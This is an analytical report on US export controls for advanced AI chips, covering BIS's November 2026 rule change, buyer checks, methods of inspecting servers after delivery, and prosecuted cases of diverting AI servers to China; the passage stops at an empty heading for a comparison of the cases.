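The November 2026 rule removed both transistor-count routes for designers that are located in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in any of these places. These designers can now overcome the presumption only as approved or authorised designers. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in a South Korean trade newspaper, gives the clearest account of the change.

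BIS describes the affected places as those that "face a license requirement" for advanced chips. This wording may leave out a country such as Israel, which is in D:4 but also in partner group A:6. An Israeli designer should therefore check the amended note to 3A090.a.

| Designer | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Approved | No change |
| An unlisted German company | Authorised, or a transistor count | No change yet |
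| An unlisted Malaysian company | A transistor count | Must become approved |
| A Chinese phone-chip company | A transistor count | No way to overcome the presumption |

The German company can be authorised without applying until 31 December 2026. After that, only companies that have applied for approval can be authorised, and the status ends 180 days after they apply. A company that applies on 31 December would lose the status at the end of June 2027 unless BIS had approved it by then. If it lost the status, it could still use the transistor count.

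Chinese companies cannot be approved, because BIS excludes any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. BIS reasons that such companies could come under significant pressure to give foundries false information.

### A camera chip from Penang

For example, a Malaysian-owned company in Penang might design a chip for security cameras. The chip would perform 20 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP would be 160, a thirtieth of the main 3A090.a limit. TSMC would make the 150-square-millimetre die on the process from the earlier example, so it would have 13.5 billion transistors. ASE, a Taiwanese company on the approved list, would package the chip and ship it to Penang.

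Before 19 November 2026, BIS presumed that this was a data centre chip, and ASE's statement about the transistor count was enough to overcome the presumption. Even without the statement, the company was unlikely to have trouble, because BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send 3A090.a chips to a Malaysian-owned buyer.

Now ASE's count makes no difference. The chip is treated as 3A090.a, and Malaysia is one of the five countries for which a licence is required. Either the designer must get BIS's approval or ASE must get a licence. Advanced Compute Manufacturing, a licence exception for chips that cross borders during production, doesn't help. Morrison Foerster report that BIS kept it in November, but in the January 2025 text it covered 3A090.a chips only if their designer was approved or authorised.

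Whether a licence is needed also depends on the shipping route. If ASE sent the finished chips straight to a camera factory in Germany, it would apparently need no licence, because BIS has dropped the worldwide requirement.

If a company in Shenzhen owned the Penang designer, ASE would need a licence whatever country the designer was in. BIS usually refuses such licences, but it is unclear whether it will do so for a camera chip that is only presumed to be an accelerator. The answer matters a great deal to Chinese designers of ordinary chips.

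### Complaints about cost and delay

The foundries reacted within days. TSMC is halting some jobs at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a US licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers will mostly be limited to older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) relays press reports that Samsung has also paused deliveries and that TSMC has put some non-Chinese designers on hold while it reviews their orders.

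In *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, Morales (2026) points to the effect on chips for phones, televisions and cars. TSMC makes Xiaomi's 2025 phone processor, which has 19 billion transistors according to Xiaomi. A chip with that many transistors could easily pass the old test, but Chinese designers can no longer use that test.

Smaller designers have a similar complaint. 이 reports that they were the main users of the transistor-count routes because they had not obtained approved status, and that South Korea's foundry and packaging companies fear losing these designers' orders. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are South Korean. In Design & Reuse's *SkyeChip sees no material impact from new US chip export restrictions*, one Malaysian designer says it does not expect trouble, though it has an incentive to reassure its investors.

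BIS answered the complaint about cost in 2025 by arguing that companies had asked for clear tests, that designers in Taiwan and partner countries account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, and that the burden is minimal because only a small number of foundries report. It has already made one concession on delay. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date for authorised designers from 13 April to 31 December, to give companies more time to apply and the agency more time to process applications.

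In the same notice, BIS estimated that it would receive 75 more advisory opinion requests, which is how companies apply for approval, and that these would take 38 hours of extra work in total, or about half an hour each. That estimate must be too low, because an applicant has to document its ownership, record-keeping and compliance.

BIS justifies the November change on security grounds, saying the government needs "critical oversight" of companies in certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. That is a good reason to review a Chinese designer of large chips, but a weaker reason to reject ASE's count for a camera chip, since BIS still accepts ASE's count when the designer is German.

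### A few factories or many resellers

The case for checking chip designers at the foundry is strong. A designer refused by TSMC has very few other foundries to try, while a buyer refused by one reseller can try hundreds more. A foundry can also measure a die, whereas a reseller can only ask a customer about its plans. TSMC also has far more to lose than a small trading company because it depends on American machines and customers.

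The same concentration means that a single mistake can let through a lot of computing power. Huawei seems to have obtained the equivalent of 790,000 H100s through one customer account at one foundry. A smuggler would need almost 99,000 eight-chip servers to get that much computing power through resellers.

The transistor test could also pass an advanced AI chip, although BIS considers a chip below the limit "very unlikely" to be one. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832. A chip with 30 billion transistors and the same performance per transistor would have a TPP of about 5,900, which is above the 3A090.a threshold. BIS's formula may overestimate the transistor count, so the largest chip that passes could be somewhat smaller. It would still be well inside 3A090.a, because a chip with the H100's performance density is covered from a TPP of only 1,600. Such a chip legally needs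 a licence even if it passes the count, but the foundry would again be relying on the customer to disclose that.

The best argument for what BIS did in November is that if a count can't rule out an accelerator, it makes sense to stop relying on it where the risk of deception is highest. A better test would have combined the count with the finished chip's speed, measured by the packaging company, which tests chips anyway. That test would have let the camera chip through.

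These checks can still miss a designer's real owner. A Chinese owner using a German front company could rely on the transistor count, and until 31 December it could also pass as an authorised designer if its paperwork was convincing. The foundry would have to find out who really owned the designer, just as a reseller has to with a buyer.

A foundry check also does not stop the diversion of genuine Nvidia chips. Nvidia is an approved designer and classifies the B200 correctly, so TSMC has no reason to hold the dies back. If someone diverts the finished server from Malaysia to China, a buyer makes the false statement months after the dies have left the factory.

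## Checking the buyer and inspecting servers after delivery

A company that sells an AI server learns where it will go mostly by asking the customer. Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, a supplement to part 732 of the EAR, the seller need not check the customer's answer unless there is a warning sign, which BIS calls a "red flag", or a specific requirement elsewhere in the EAR. If there is a red flag, the seller must look into the use, the user and the destination.

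If the answers don't explain the red flag, the seller should drop the sale or give BIS the facts, usually in a licence application. A seller who goes ahead anyway risks being found to have had "knowledge" of a violation.

BIS warns companies not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to keep customers from discussing the destination. Such a policy would not protect the company, and BIS would usually treat it as an aggravating factor. What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge, so a worrying email to a junior salesperson can make the company liable.

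### Warning signs for data centres

Most of the 29 red flags in the general guidance suit any product. The customer pays cash for something very expensive, declines installation, or names a freight forwarder as the final destination. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds 11 for advanced chips and servers, including these:

- The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, or has received far more since.
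- The seller cannot find out where the servers will be installed or where the customer's parent company is.
- The data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers.
- A company that rents out computing cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

The first of these is too broad to be much use alone, because every data centre company founded since 2022 meets it. The question about power and cooling is more useful, because a front company can easily invent a business plan but would have trouble showing a grid connection for a building that doesn't exist.

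BIS recommends that the seller get a written attestation about the infrastructure, and calls it best practice to visit the site or send an independent auditor. Skipping the visit is not in itself illegal, but the published list makes it harder for the seller to argue later that nobody could have known. *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, an article by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, treats the guidance as preparation for enforcement cases about what a seller knew.

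The 2025 BIS guidance recommends extra scrutiny for data centres that can run 10 megawatts or more of advanced servers, a threshold that needs updating. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 10 megawatts would power roughly 1,000 of them, excluding cooling. The November 2026 control on remote computing can apply from as few as 95 such servers, which need only about one megawatt. An exporter who looks closely only at the larger sites would miss many smaller ones that the control can cover.

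The attestation that BIS suggests for companies renting out computing is also too narrow, because it covers only training AI models for customers with parent companies in D:5 or Macau. The November control covers running models as well, so the exporter now has to ask how much computing those customers get for any purpose.

### Tracing who owns the buyer

For an advanced chip, the seller needs to know where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Avellar and Grunewald write that exporters mostly just collect documents to confirm that the customer is not a shell or front company. For high-risk sales, they propose that exporters also record the customer's beneficial owners and their percentage stakes, its directors and the address of every facility, and screen all of these against the government's lists. Commercial software can do much of the searching. Avellar and Grunewald rate the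 effectiveness of these checks as medium, because a database with old or missing records will not reveal a carefully hidden owner.

BIS's Affiliates Rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to foreign companies owned 50% or more by listed companies, is still suspended. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), filed four days before the suspension was due to end, continues it to 10 January 2027. BIS writes both "until" and "through" that date, which leaves it unclear whether the suspension covers 10 January itself, so a cautious exporter will have its ownership checks ready by the 10th.

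The suspension of the Affiliates Rule makes little difference to a B200 sold to a Chinese company's subsidiary, because the headquarters test already requires a licence. It matters more for an H20, which is outside 3A090, for subsidiaries of listed companies based outside D:5 and Macau, and for joint ventures. If a listed Chinese company and a Malaysian company each own half of a data centre, it may be unclear which is the ultimate parent, but the Affiliates Rule would apply because the listed company owns 50%.

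The rule would also change what a seller must do when it is unsure about a buyer. The ordinary guidance usually lets a seller proceed after asking and receiving a plausible answer. Under Red Flag 29, which BIS suspended with the rest of the rule, a seller who knows that a listed company owns part of the buyer would have to work out the percentage. A seller who couldn't do so would have to get any licence that the owner's listing would require.

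### Who is liable after a resale

Suppose that 50 servers pass through the sales channel from the earlier example and end up in China. Leaving aside the licence now needed for Malaysia, each company's liability depends on what it knew:

| Company | What it knew | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | It sold the chips to an established server builder | Not liable |
| Server builder | One salesperson had an email mentioning delivery to Shenzhen | Probably liable, because the company may be taken to know what its employee knew |
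| Distributor | The reseller had signed a statement that the servers would stay in Malaysia | Not liable, if nothing looked wrong |
| Reseller | The buyer paid cash, had no data centre and declined installation | Liable if it sold without resolving these red flags |
| Buyer | It planned the shipment to China | Liable for the unlicensed reexport |

The knowledge standard weakens with each resale because a company sees only its own customer. The distributor deals with a real reseller that has a website and a trading history. The odd behaviour appears at the last sale, where the seller may be a small foreign firm with little to lose. BIS also lets companies repeat a customer's statements in their own documents if there are no red flags. One false statement can end up in several companies' files, where the copies look like independent confirmation.

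BIS guidance partly addresses uncertainty about who will ultimately own or use an item. Red Flag 21 treats that uncertainty as a warning sign, and BIS names advanced computing items among those for which a seller would typically know the final owner or user. BIS also suggests that customers promise to comply with the EAR and pass the same duty on to whoever buys from them.

Neither buyer checks nor inspections after delivery fit well with how distributors work. The 2025 guidance lists "maintained for stock" as one of the normal answers a customer can give about its plans, but a distributor buying for stock cannot name the final user. The seller could require the distributor to name each end user before it releases a server. A distributor's promise to question its own customers is weaker, because the seller never finds out whether it did.

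A seller can also learn about a diversion after the sale. Red Flag 22 covers requests to service or upgrade an item whose licence history is uncertain. If someone in Shenzhen requests repairs to a server sold for use in Malaysia, the company that receives the request has to resolve the uncertainty about its licence history before doing the work.

### How BIS checks deliveries

BIS's own inspections are called end-use checks. A pre-license check looks at the buyer before shipment, and a post-shipment verification looks for the goods afterwards. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), on exports that might reach Russia and Belarus, describes the process. A specialist picks a suspicious shipment from shipping records, licences and intelligence reports. BIS then notifies the foreign government or the company, and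 an officer visits, collects evidence and recommends one of three ratings:

- **Favourable:** the user has the item and is using it as the licence and the regulations allow.
- **Unfavourable:** there are signs of diversion, unauthorised use or another violation.
- **Unverified:** the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the company would not cooperate or nobody could find it.

Of 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, 544 were favourable, 38 were unfavourable, meaning officers found signs of a violation, and 94 were unverified, meaning officers did not complete the check.

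The auditors also criticised how specialists chose the shipments. Most of those interviewed did not know about BIS's targeting guidelines or did not use them. One searched shipments from the past 12 months and another went back five years. They did much of the selection by hand, using spreadsheets to choose from millions of records.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counts 642 post-shipment verifications for 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, or about one for every 14,600. Ninety-nine were still open in BIS's system, including 23 that no one had carried out. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the audit. A supervisor partly blamed the software, which cannot alert staff to overdue checks. Because of the delays, specialists had not added the Chinese parties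 in 13 unsatisfactory checks to a watch list. BIS has since acted on those cases and agreed to monitor checks more closely.

These figures cover all kinds of goods, so they don't show how often BIS looks for AI servers. They are also of little use for measuring smuggling through third countries, since a server diverted through Malaysia appears in the records as a delivery to Malaysia. Because specialists try to pick suspicious shipments to check, nobody can use the share of bad ratings to estimate how common diversion is.

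### Five ways to look for the servers

Avellar and Grunewald assess five methods that need no special features in the chip. They describe cost in words, without dollar figures, and base their ratings on their own judgement rather than on tests.

| Method | Effectiveness | Cost and burden | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | Low | Low, and software can do much of the reading | Forged papers and hidden owners |
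| Site inspection | High | High in labour and travel, and intrusive | Staged equipment |
| Remote video from fixed cameras | Medium | Lower than a visit, after installation | Synthetic or manipulated video |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Low, with no cameras to install | Staging, or manipulated live video |
| Random return requests | High | Shipping, secure storage and trained staff | Swapped serial numbers and replicas |

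In document tracing, an auditor follows a random sample of chips from the factory to the data centre. The auditor compares the licence and invoice with the carrier's tracking data, then with the log of what arrived. Document tracing works best for direct sales by US companies and their subsidiaries, because an auditor can't easily get a foreign reseller's records.

Before a site inspection, the company sends a list of serial numbers and a map of the racks, which the inspector then checks against the equipment on site. The paper's high rating for this method is generous, because the paper defines a method with that rating as difficult to evade even for a well-resourced buyer linked to a state, yet it also cites prosecutors' allegations that men affiliated with Super Micro staged non-working replicas for an inspection. A visit probably deserves the rating only if the inspector turns the machines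 on.

Both video methods depend on proving that the footage is real. Fixed cameras can be placed in view of one another and carry a digital certificate, so that nobody can replace one unnoticed. In a walkthrough, an employee carries the camera while the auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. The code shows only that the video is live, so the paper relies on signed location data from the camera and a comparison with known details of the site to confirm which building the employee is in.

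A random return request, the most unusual of the five, would have BIS choose a chip by serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send it to a US embassy or similar office. The paper argues that the deadline helps confirm that the chip was already in the country. However, a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler who could get the chip back through customs might meet the deadline. The request would still inconvenience smugglers, who would need to be able to return any diverted chip at short notice.

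According to the paper, honest owners would also face little disruption, because they already replace failed chips. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a data centre with 8,000 chips would replace about 36 a year. Requests for 20 more would increase the replacement work by over half, although BIS could lend replacements from a reserve.

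All five methods test what the owner has declared, so an inspector with a perfect list for a data centre in Johor will not find a second building that nobody mentioned. International nuclear inspectors once relied heavily on visits to declared facilities, which contributed to their failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before the early 1990s.

They also don't show who is using the chips, which has mattered since November 2026 because of the control on remote computing. The paper proposes auditing cloud companies' allocation logs and bills, and gives this method a rating of medium. The audit would add up the operations each customer ran over a period. BIS's new threshold applies to capacity instead, so an auditor would have to record how many chips customers with parent companies in Country Group D:5 or Macau had at any one time.

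### What a check of 20 servers can find

Suppose a data centre should have 1,000 servers and 100 are missing. An inspector picks 20 serial numbers at random from the delivery list and asks to see those machines. The chance that the first is present is 900/1,000. If it is, the chance that the second is present is 899/999, and so on. Multiplying all 20 fractions gives a 0.119 chance that every machine is present, so the chance of finding at least one missing is about 88%.

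| Servers missing out of 1,000 | Chance that a check of 20 finds a gap | Servers to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88% | 29 |
| 10 | 18% | 258 |
| 1 | 2% | 950 |

A short visit will therefore usually detect a large diversion but often miss a small one. A full count would find any gap but takes longer.

The inspector must choose the 20 servers from the list, because a sample taken from the racks would include only servers that are present and could never reveal a missing one.

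The calculation also assumes that the inspector can tell the right server from a fake. If the operator has filled the racks with 100 empty cases carrying copies of the missing servers' labels, an inspector who reads only labels will find nothing missing, even after checking all 1,000. If the inspector recognises a fake one time in four, a check of 20 has about a 40% chance of exposing the fraud. So if fakes are possible, examining each machine more closely can help more than checking a larger sample.

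### Why a label is weak evidence

A serial number on the chassis identifies only the case, and anyone with a label printer can copy it. Even a genuine label on a genuine case does not show that the eight accelerators, the parts a smuggler mostly wants, are still inside.

Recent AI chips can give better evidence through attestation. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware. The inspector then uses the manufacturer's records to confirm which chip signed. An empty case cannot reply, and a recorded reply would contain the wrong number. The inspector should first disconnect the server from outside networks, because otherwise a chip elsewhere could send the reply.

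Getting signed replies from chips takes longer than reading a label, and the server has to be running. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then using signed replies for confirmation. In the example, an inspector who got a signed reply from all eight chips in each of the 20 servers would again have an 88% chance of finding a gap, whether or not any chips were fake.

### The missing registry

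An inspector also needs to know which chips should be there, and no complete registry exists. Export filings and licence applications don't show current inventories, and a server shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia doesn't produce a US export filing because it isn't shipped from the United States. Nvidia can know the serial number of each chip it sells but not who owns the chip after it has been resold twice.

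The main exception is the inventory logs of Data Center Validated End Users. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (BIS, 2024) created this category so that approved data centres in certain countries could receive chips more easily. The best records therefore cover operators that BIS already trusts.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a central BIS registry of chip serial numbers and owners. BIS could use it to pick chips for return requests and to notice when two companies report the same chip. Manufacturers could supply the first entries, but resellers would have to report every later sale and data centres every replacement. Recording sales between foreign countries would again depend on cooperation between governments. Even a partial registry would help, since investigators who found a chip in the wrong place could trace it to its last reported owner.

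### Private auditors

BIS is too small to visit many data centres itself. It makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all products, according to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. Grunewald proposes that importers of certain goods hire private auditors. BIS would accredit the auditing firms, approve their inspection plans and penalise any that did not carry them out. Accounting firms and industrial testing companies could apply for accreditation. For AI chips, the standard method would be a random site visit in which the auditor counts the servers and examines a few closely.

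Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visit larger sites more often. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the price of the chips. That is about $3,000 a visit, which seems low for international travel and a day or more of skilled work, though the proposal calls it an upper bound. Even if they cost ten times as much, the total would be 0.05% of the price of the chips, so expense is a poor reason to reject the idea. The 95% figure is harder to rely on, because it presumably depends on inspectors finding every missing chip at the sites they visit, even when copied labels hide its absence.

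A private auditor also relies less on the host government for access than a US official abroad does, because the data centre can agree to visits in its purchase contract. BIS could make such an agreement a condition of a licence. It has had many more chances to do so since November 2026, because Malaysian-owned and Singaporean-owned data centres now need licences. American-owned data centres in the same countries are exempt, so BIS could not use this method for them.

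The weak point of these inspections is that the importer pays the auditor. An importer that chooses its own auditor will prefer one that causes no trouble, and an auditor that reports a diversion may lose a customer. BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning auditors at random and repeating some of their inspections without notice.

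## What the documented diversion cases show

In the largest case so far, US prosecutors allege that smugglers filled a warehouse with fake servers to deceive the seller's auditors and, later, a Commerce Department officer. Other American cases involve a Florida company whose name suggested a real estate business, a Texas shell company and a made-up brand of electronics. Prosecutors in Taiwan and Singapore have also charged people under their own laws in cases involving AI servers.

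Few of these cases are over. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five American prosecutions, with some guilty pleas, some judgments and one decision excluding key evidence. A judgment can follow a guilty plea, so the judgments don't necessarily mean that a jury has convicted anyone. Apart from what defendants have admitted, the accounts of these schemes are allegations that prosecutors still have to prove.

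### Super Micro and the replica servers

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert servers made by Super Micro, a California company. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and they had executives of a company in South-East Asia order the servers in that company's name. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its site in Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer from there. The buyer then had a shipping firm repack them in unmarked boxes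 and send them to China. To get the orders past Super Micro's compliance staff, the men and the buyer's executives produced documents that named the buyer as the end user.

The buyer purchased a total of about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and news reports often give this as the value of the diverted goods. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, uses a much lower figure, $510 million, which is a minimum for the servers diverted between late April and mid-May 2025. Neither figure is a total for what reached China. At $300,000 to $500,000 per server, $510 million would be roughly 1,000 to 1,700 servers in about three weeks.

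In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team checked the buyer's stock and recorded 2,107 servers, which would hold 16,856 accelerators at eight per server. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the team saw non-working replicas. EconoTimes also reports an allegation that one auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer in South-East Asia.

Switching on a few of the 2,107 machines would have helped reveal replicas that a more careful count would have missed. Even if only half were replicas, a random sample of three would have had an 87.5% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.5³).

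The men allegedly kept some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December. The day before the inspection, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Prosecutors say Sun then answered the officer's questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer.

The inspection may not have failed. The Justice Department describes the staging as "an attempt to pass" it and does not give the officer's conclusion. Prosecutors brought charges three months later, and investigators may already have been suspicious when the officer arrived. Super Micro's audit is the clearer failure, because prosecutors describe the replicas as a way to deceive the company's compliance team.

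### What Sun admitted and what the others deny

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, which AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods from the United States, defraud the country and obstruct justice. EconoTimes reports that the written plea agreement, dated 12 November, requires Sun to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York, and the court will sentence him on 8 September 2027.

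The plea establishes Sun's guilt but not Liaw's or Chang's. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang remains at large, and Reuters could not reach his lawyer. Sun may testify before a jury in Liaw's case, but the jurors will know that Sun has a reason to please the prosecutors.

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro and refer to it only as a US manufacturer. The company says that the men's actions violated its policies and that it is cooperating. It ended its contract with Sun and cut ties with Liaw and Chang. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that in August the company denied that its current senior leaders had known about the scheme.

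That denial matters because BIS takes the view that what one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge. Liaw was a senior vice president and a director, so on a strict reading Super Micro might have had "knowledge" through him. The company's best answer is that the men allegedly deceived its own compliance staff, which makes it look more like a victim than a participant. BIS could test that argument in a civil case without having to prove a crime.

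### Megaspeed and the December indictment

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors announced a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one. It adds a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and alleges that the men diverted servers for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, and its customers, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, reports that this was apparently the first time US law enforcement had officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling.

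Shao is a Chinese citizen who owns several companies. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), citing the Justice Department's announcement, reports that one of them develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. Prosecutors allege that he paid for the servers, arranged their shipment to China and used his companies to hide who the orders were for. He is a fugitive, probably in China.

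Several organisations had become suspicious of Megaspeed long before the indictment. This sequence combines official statements in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) with allegations in Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026):

| Date | What happened, or allegedly happened |
|---|---|
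| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation into possible diversion |
| Late February 2025 | Super Micro's compliance staff put a hold on Megaspeed |
| After the hold | Liaw allegedly asks Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, with Megaspeed as the real buyer |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department requests records from Nvidia |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visit a site in Singapore with local police |
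| July 2025 | Liaw allegedly urges Shao to order 256 servers |

Super Micro's check on Megaspeed is a rare example of a customer check that gave the right warning. Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed was not a customer because it could not pass the compliance process. Liaw then allegedly looked for a buyer that could pass it. A database search on the Japanese company might have found nothing wrong, because the company was real and the false statement was about whose order it was.

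A seller could have asked the Japanese company where it would install and power 1,000 servers. But the person with the most reason to ask had allegedly arranged the order himself, and he was senior to the people who ran the checks.

Megaspeed says it is conducting an internal inquiry and has described its business as "legitimate and lawful". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told lawmakers that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and promised to find out. He told the Senate Banking Committee under oath that diversion probably came from a "customer's customer's customer". This fits the long sales channels for AI servers, although a company on Nvidia's own no-sell list was presumably closer to Nvidia than that.

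Jensen Huang has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), who used to run Megaspeed, and Oreskovic reports that it continued after Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or Jensen Huang of taking part in the scheme, and the Attorney General said the Justice Department had no evidence that he had broken the law. The indictment does not name Alice Huang or allege wrongdoing by her. House Democrats have asked the Commerce Department whether Nvidia contacted investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry. The relevant fact for the checks is that Nvidia eventually refused to sell to Megaspeed, about a month after the government asked for its records.

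The indictment concerns servers that allegedly went to China. If Megaspeed had kept servers in South-East Asia and rented them to Chinese companies, it would have been much less clear in 2025 whether this was legal, because BIS had not yet imposed its control on remote computing. An investigator who finds Chinese customers in Megaspeed's accounts therefore still has to find out where the servers were.

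### American companies as the first buyer

The Super Micro scheme allegedly depended on a foreign buyer, but in several other cases a small American company bought the chips and exported them itself.

In November 2025, prosecutors in Tampa charged four people over GPUs sold through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that they say never completed a real estate deal. Dennis reports that the group received $3.89 million by wire from China and exported 400 Nvidia A100s through Malaysia and Thailand, and that agents stopped a later shipment of 50 H200s. The 400 A100s have about the same combined TPP as 126 H100s, so this operation was small compared with the Super Micro case, which allegedly involved $510 million in three weeks.

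Janford's attempt to buy 400 data centre GPUs should have worried any seller, because it was a property company and presumably had nowhere to run them. But prosecutors also charged an Alabama dealer who allegedly supplied GPUs to the group. If the allegation is true, there was no innocent seller to notice the warning signs.

In the larger Houston case, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The scheme involved exporting or trying to export $160 million of H100s and H200s, which would be about 5,300 GPUs at $30,000 each. Hsu bought chips from a North Carolina supplier and shipped them abroad as "adapter modules" and "computer servers", according to Dennis. The US attorney in Houston said Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources".

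Prosecutors charged two other men in the same investigation, alleging that buyers told sellers the GPUs were for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand, where exports did not require a licence. At a US warehouse, workers allegedly replaced the Nvidia markings with the name of a nonexistent brand, SANDKYAN. A customs officer who looked up a SANDKYAN adapter would find no datasheet, and so would have no TPP figure and no reason to suspect that the adapter belonged in 3A090.

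At least two cases come from Los Angeles. On 1 October 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company in the San Gabriel Valley. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) describes a three-count indictment over more than $300 million of servers, which Lui allegedly sent to China through third countries with false paperwork. Dennis identifies the company as Earthmade Computer and the transit point as Kuala Lumpur, and says $176 million moved by wire. An FBI official went further, saying Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. Lui has yet to face trial, and that claim will need evidence about the final customer as well as the route.

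In the earlier case, prosecutors charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran ALX Solutions, in August 2025. This appears to be the Los Angeles case in EconoTimes' overview, in which shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore left the United States with paperwork that looked valid. Prosecutors said exports to those countries did not require licences at the time. They also said ALX's money came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China rather than from the supposed recipients of the goods. When a US export officer in Singapore tried to verify one large order, the supposed buyer was not at its address.

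The Singapore visit was a modest success for end-use checks because it revealed a problem that the export documents could not show, though only after the goods had left. ALX's bank could have seen the mismatch in payments earlier, even if its supplier could not.

A March 2026 case shows the same pattern at an earlier stage. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* names Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, who allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company for shipment to China through Thailand.

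When a front company in Florida or Texas buys GPUs from a dealer in another state, the sale is not an export, so the dealer files no export record and has no foreign destination to check. The dealer would still break the law if it knew the buyer planned an illegal export, but an ordinary domestic order does not require it to name a foreign end user. When the front company exports the GPUs, it writes the description, destination and recipient's name on the documents Customs sees, and it is the only company with a motive to falsify them.

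### Cases in Taiwan and Singapore

On 24 August 2026, the Keelung District Prosecutors Office in Taiwan indicted nine people over the alleged illegal export of servers containing Nvidia's B300, a newer chip than the B200. According to EconoTimes, 74 of 130 servers allegedly entered China. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* describes the alleged scheme as a five-point strategy to exploit and avoid customs controls.

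If each server had eight accelerators, the 74 servers that allegedly reached China held 592. Even if the B300 were no faster than the B200, these accelerators' combined TPP would be about 21 million, well over BIS's new threshold for remote computing. Either customs stopped the other 56 servers, the smugglers had not moved them yet, or they went elsewhere. Each possibility would lead to a different conclusion about how well Taiwan's controls worked.

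Singapore charged three men in February 2025 in cases involving about $390 million. Prosecutors accuse them of defrauding server suppliers, including Dell and Super Micro, by lying about who would use the machines. The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia. Singapore's government said it had acted on an anonymous tip and did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

The charge in Singapore is fraud, not a breach of US export law, so prosecutors don't have to enforce American licence requirements or prove that a server reached China. It may be enough to show that the buyer promised to be the end user and never intended to keep the machines. A signed end-user statement may not stop a dishonest buyer, but it can give a foreign prosecutor a case that is much easier to prove than an illegal reexport.

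### The cases side by side

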